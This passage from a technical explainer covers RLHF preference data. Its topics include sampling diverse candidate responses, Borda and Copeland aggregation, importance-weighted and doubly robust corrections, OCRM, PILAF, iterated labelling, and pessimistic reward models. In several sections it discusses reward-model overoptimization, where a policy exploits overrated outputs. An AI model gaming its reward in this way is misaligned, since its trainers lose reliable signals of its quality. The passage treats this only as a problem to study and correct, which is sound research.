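A mix can also leave out the outputs that people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, both groups have to choose between secular replies, so their labels can't record this difference in preference.

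The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure how common this is. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with three responses chosen to express different values and one default response from a Llama model. The team analyzed the results using two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

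People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all of the 21 language models gave answers on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. Raising the temperature did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied, since different wording can express the same values. *PERSONA* (2024), an earlier project that built preference data from simulated people, also warned that answers from leading models may be too similar to represent a population's views.

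Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer of one kind makes others of that kind less likely to appear in the same set. They use a single prompt to ask a model for four responses representing "diverse values", without naming any values. Because the model writes all four together, it can make each differ from the others.

| Sampling method | Sets of four with a traditional answer | Sets of four with a survival answer |
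|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 15% | 30% |
| Negatively correlated samples | 60% | 53% |

Spreading the answers out can't explain all of this gain. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt, a set of four independent samples includes one about 15% of the time. Even if no set contained two, only 16% of sets would include one. To reach 60%, at least 15% of the answers must be traditional, so the prompt must also make such answers more common. The Borda result implies that this change in the mix can alter which answers rank highest when people disagree. The method also draws the candidates jointly, so the guarantees for independent samples no longer apply.

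The team then tested whether training could teach a model each of the four values. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer closer to the chosen value. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat their original versions only about half the time, whether the answers came from one model or from all 21. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers from one model beat their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time.

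The same judge labelled the answers and scored the results, which makes the comparison between sampling methods consistent but doesn't show how people would rate the trained models. The judge agreed with hand labels on 86% of 120 comparisons for one scale and 78% for the other. The experiment also involved teaching only one value at a time, so it doesn't test what a single reward model would learn from a divided population.

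Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default Llama response. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how people's opinions differ on the same responses. People also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

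### The case for ranking by average win rate

Putting B first in the three-output example may be right, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda counts favour broadly accepted answers over ones that a narrower majority likes and others strongly oppose. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that has to give many people the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong preferences, as average utility does, could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful.

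*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model with any function that never decreases. Two outputs with different fitted strengths can then have the same predicted chance of winning, so the paper recommends ranking outputs by Borda count instead of fitted strength.

Critics object that Borda counts favour bland answers. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first under any mix of compared outputs. Paid labellers who see random pairs have little reason to misreport, but an organized group on a public voting site might.

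Some teams unintentionally avoid Borda counts by collecting several judgements on each pair and training only on the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A would come first whatever the mix of compared outputs, but the reward model would no longer learn that 40% of people like A least.

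These arguments support counting wins against a sensible set of alternatives, but not against whatever set the sampling happened to produce. An election has a fixed list of candidates, each counted once, whereas when a team labels random pairs from its policy, each opponent counts in proportion to how often the policy writes it. An answer that appears in ten different wordings therefore has ten times the weight of an equally acceptable answer that appears once.

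## Correcting for the way outputs were selected

A team can correct for biased selection if it knows how likely each pair was to be picked. Suppose hard pairs make up 10% of a pool, but the team spends half of its 1,000 labels on them. Its reward model predicts the labeller's choice on 60% of the hard pairs and 85% of the easy ones. The model's accuracy is therefore 72.5% on the labelled pairs but 82.5% on the whole pool.

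Importance weighting, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) traces to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, gives each label the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the pair's probability under the distribution the team cares about, and $q$ is the probability that the selection rule picks it. Here, hard pairs get a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$ and easy pairs $0.9/0.5=1.8$. The weighted accuracy is 82.5%, as it should be.

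The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half the labels now count for little. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{1640} \approx 610$$

The 1,000 weighted labels estimate accuracy about as precisely as 610 random labels would. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 random labels.

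A team can also use the weights in training, by multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward model can represent the true rewards, this only adds noise, because the mix of pairs doesn't bias the reward model. The weights matter when the reward model can fit some pairs better only by fitting others worse. Even then, the team has to choose $p$. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the team could use weights to restore any share of C, but would need another way to decide which share is right.

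Predictions can make an estimate less dependent on the weights. Suppose the team had expected 70% accuracy on hard pairs and 90% on easy ones, which averages to 88% over the pool. The accuracy measured from the labels is 10 points lower on hard pairs and 5 points lower on easy ones. Weighting these differences by each group's share of the pool, 10% and 90%, lowers the estimate by 5.5 points, to 82.5%. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust, because it is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to preference training, using importance weights to correct the errors of a preference model.

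### When correcting the bias makes training worse

Simple weights are slightly wrong if a team labels each pair at most once, because every label changes the pool that remains. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that allow for this. With $N$ items in the pool and $M$ labels in total, the $m$-th labelled item gets the weight

$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

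where $q_m$ is the probability of picking that item on that draw. If the pool in the example contains 10,000 pairs, a hard pair's weight falls from 0.28 on the first draw to 0.11 on the last, because the rule becomes more likely to pick each hard pair that remains. The average is still 0.2. With random selection, every weight is 1.

The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). A simpler version, the plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE), is also unbiased but tends to give early labels more weight than late ones, which usually makes it less precise.

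Farquhar and colleagues then trained models on the corrected loss. In a linear regression, unusual points chosen for labelling had pulled the fitted line away from the best line for the whole pool, and the weights moved it back towards that line. They also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, using images selected by a randomized form of BALD. The correction slightly reduced this network's accuracy. In several variations of the experiment, it made little difference or did slight harm.

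Their explanation is that two biases had been partly cancelling out. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low, while selecting hard examples raises that loss. Correcting for the selection removes only the second bias.

Reward models are also flexible neural networks, so weighting their training loss may not help, although Farquhar and colleagues did not test language models or human comparisons. A linear head on a frozen language model is closer to the regression case if it has many more labels than features. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for testing a finished model, because a finished model can no longer overfit to the test labels.

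### Outputs with no chance of selection

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of selection, because they have no labels to weight. If a rule never picks 5% of the pairs, and the reward model is wrong on half of those pairs, the corrected error rate is 2.5 percentage points too low.

Many active selection rules have this problem because they always take the highest-scoring pair, which gives every other pair zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking pairs at random with probabilities that rise with the score, or picking uniformly in a small share of draws. If a team picks 10% of the pairs it labels uniformly at random from the pool, no pair's simple weight can exceed 10.

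Weighting cannot recover outputs that the policy never wrote, because they are not in the pool, and even rare outputs are hard to recover. In the example of vague requests, only about 4 of the misled policy's 2,000 answers asked a question. Weighting the answers to match the ideal policy gives each of these a weight of about 220 and leaves an effective sample size of about 20.

### Reweighting old labels as the policy changes

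During RLHF, the policy moves away from the outputs that people labelled. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old labels instead of buying new ones. Each comparison gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi$ is the current one. If the current policy writes one answer three times as often and the other half as often, the weight is 1.5. The method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works in stages:

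1. The reward model trains on the labelled pairs, and the policy trains on 100,000 of its own outputs.
2. A program computes the weights for the new policy, and the reward model trains again on the same labels with these weights.
3. The policy continues training with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many labels. Weights for whole answers can be very large. For example, if the policy makes each of 100 word-pieces 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 14,000 into 1.01. This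 reduces the noise but reintroduces some of the bias.

The table shows the share of comparisons in which the trained policy beat the dataset's reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and judged the results.

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
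| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The method increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes in one test. It also needs the original policy's probability for every labelled answer, which a team may not have for a public dataset.

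Most of the gain probably comes from moving the reference for the KL penalty, not from the weights. In a test with the smallest policy, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. The last 1.1 points could be noise, since they come from single runs and ordinary training had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs. A small difference is unsurprising, because weights so close to 1 barely change the reward model's loss.

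Moving the reference can also make rare answers rarer, as in the example of vague requests. Ackermann and colleagues measured a slight loss of variety. After three stages, 20 answers to a chat prompt had 11.3 distinct meanings on average, compared with 11.9 after ordinary training.

### Sampling pairs to suit the policy's goal

A team that is still collecting labels can build a correction into the sampling. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between the DPO loss and the policy's objective. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true reward gap between two answers and $\Delta$ the gap implied by the policy. The best update for the policy depends on $\Delta^*-\Delta$, but the DPO update depends on $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ flattens as the gap widens, so DPO corrects errors too weakly on pairs with a wide gap.

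PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback) compensates by sampling wide-gap pairs more often. For half of the pairs, both answers come from the current policy. For the other half, one answer comes from each of two altered policies:

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x)\propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)},\qquad \pi^{-}(y \mid x)\propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the policy's implied reward. The first altered policy moves further from the reference policy, and the second moves back towards it. The exact version of the method multiplies a pair's ordinary sampling probability by a factor proportional to one over the slope of the logistic curve at $\Delta$. This factor is about 14 times as large for a pair with an implied gap of 4 as for a pair with no gap.

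Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that, with this sampling, the average DPO update points in the direction that most increases true reward minus the KL penalty, apart from a second-order error. The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For language models, the researchers use an approximation that adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Sampling a pair takes about 1.5 times the usual compute, and the number of labels stays the same.

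They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with labels from a reward model. In one test, they collected the second round of labels in a single large batch, and in the other, they collected labels at every training step.

| Sampling | Reward, second round | KL, second round | Reward, every step | KL, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | -10.16 | 35.20 | -4.96 | 21.50 |
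| Best and worst of eight by implied reward | -10.13 | 32.38 | -5.54 | 12.35 |
| Current and reference policy, with an exploration bonus | -10.51 | 22.86 | -6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | -9.80 | 25.01 | -4.88 | 15.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty in both tests. In the second round, it matched the other methods' final rewards with around 40% less training and a similar saving in labels. When labels were collected at every step, it ended with nearly the same reward as ordinary sampling but stayed closer to the reference policy. The paper gives no margins of error. The simulated labeller followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the proof assumes.

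PILAF does little to recover answers the policy has stopped writing. In the example of vague requests, with $\beta=0.1$ as in these experiments, the policy that moves back towards the reference would ask a question about 0.3% of the time, up from 0.2%.

### Collecting fresh labels at set intervals

Reweighting and PILAF both change how a team uses its labels or samples its pairs. Three simpler measures address different problems:

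| Measure | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels at set intervals | Reward errors on the policy's new outputs | More labelling and repeated training |
| A random sample reserved for evaluation | Misleading accuracy figures | Labels that cannot be used for training |
| Pessimism about poorly covered outputs | A policy that exploits overrated outputs | Good outputs that are also poorly covered |

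Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the first measure over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a large reward model labelled the answers, and a smaller one trained on the labels. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round as the small reward model came closer to the large one. The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four.

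Training on labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, which supports what Meta did for Llama 3's reward model. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, like the misled policy in the example of vague requests. Wolf and colleagues used simulated labels and very small models, with a policy of 410 million parameters.

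Shorter intervals between retraining help more but take more computing. In their periodic method, Asghari and colleagues retrain from scratch on all labels collected so far. With 200,000 labels, that means about eight rounds, and the training covers 36 rounds' worth of labels instead of eight. Halving the interval would raise this to the equivalent of 68 rounds of the original size. Their online method avoids this repeated training by updating the existing models.

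*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to collect labels on outputs closer to those the current policy produces. Doing so reduces the part of the paper's error bound that comes from the mismatch between the labelled outputs and the policy's outputs. The theory doesn't give a formula for how many labels to collect.

### Reserving a random sample for evaluation

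A team can avoid weights in evaluation by labelling a random sample of current outputs and keeping it out of training. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) calls random test sets the predominant practice in machine learning. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that selection bias does far more harm in testing than in training. Weighting the training labels can't replace the separate sample, because the reward model has already been fitted to those labels.

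If the team in the first example reserves 200 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. That is enough to show that the raw score of 72.5% is too low, but the sample is too small to check small categories of request, since a category that makes up 5% of requests would supply only about ten pairs. The team also has to draw a new sample when the policy changes.

Choosing test pairs actively can make the estimate more precise. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that random sampling and LURE are both unbiased, so LURE is better only if a good selection rule lowers its variance. In the example, giving hard pairs the best share of labels, about 15%, lowers the standard error only from 1.20 to 1.18 points, and giving them half the labels raises it. A random sample is therefore a sensible default unless a team can predict errors much more precisely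 than by sorting pairs into hard and easy.

### Pessimism about poorly covered outputs

When labelling has ended, a team can make the policy avoid outputs whose rewards are uncertain. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) sets out a simple version from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues:

$$r_{\mathrm{pess}}(y) = \hat r(y) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n(y)}}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of comparisons that include output $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the reverse of the optimism used in exploration, which favoured Y over X in the bandit example. Subtracting one standard deviation instead of adding it gives 0.9 for X and 0.2 for Y, so the policy keeps X, the answer known to be good.

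*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) explains the problem that pessimism addresses. Suppose a poor answer appears in only one comparison, against an answer that is two points better. The poor answer has a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, no other label would contradict the result, and DPO would keep raising the poor answer's probability relative to the better one's.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the KL penalty alone does not prevent such errors. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy well, not every policy that training might consider. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for partial coverage. Some earlier methods required the team to know which policy generated the labelled answers, or to have one close to it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing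 the data distribution* (2026) removes this requirement, which would help with public datasets.

The experimental evidence is more limited. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy still performed well when trained without a KL penalty on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Its proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* notes that neural reward models may also break another common assumption, that rewards stay within fixed limits.

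Free text rarely repeats exactly, so a language model also needs an uncertainty estimate in place of the count $n(y)$. A committee's disagreement is only a rough substitute, because pessimism won't lower an output's score by much if all the members overrate it by similar amounts.

Pessimism also makes it harder to recover good outputs that are rare in the data. In the example of vague requests, answers that ask questions are both underrated and rare, so a pessimistic reward model would score them even lower. To correct this, people would have to compare more of them.
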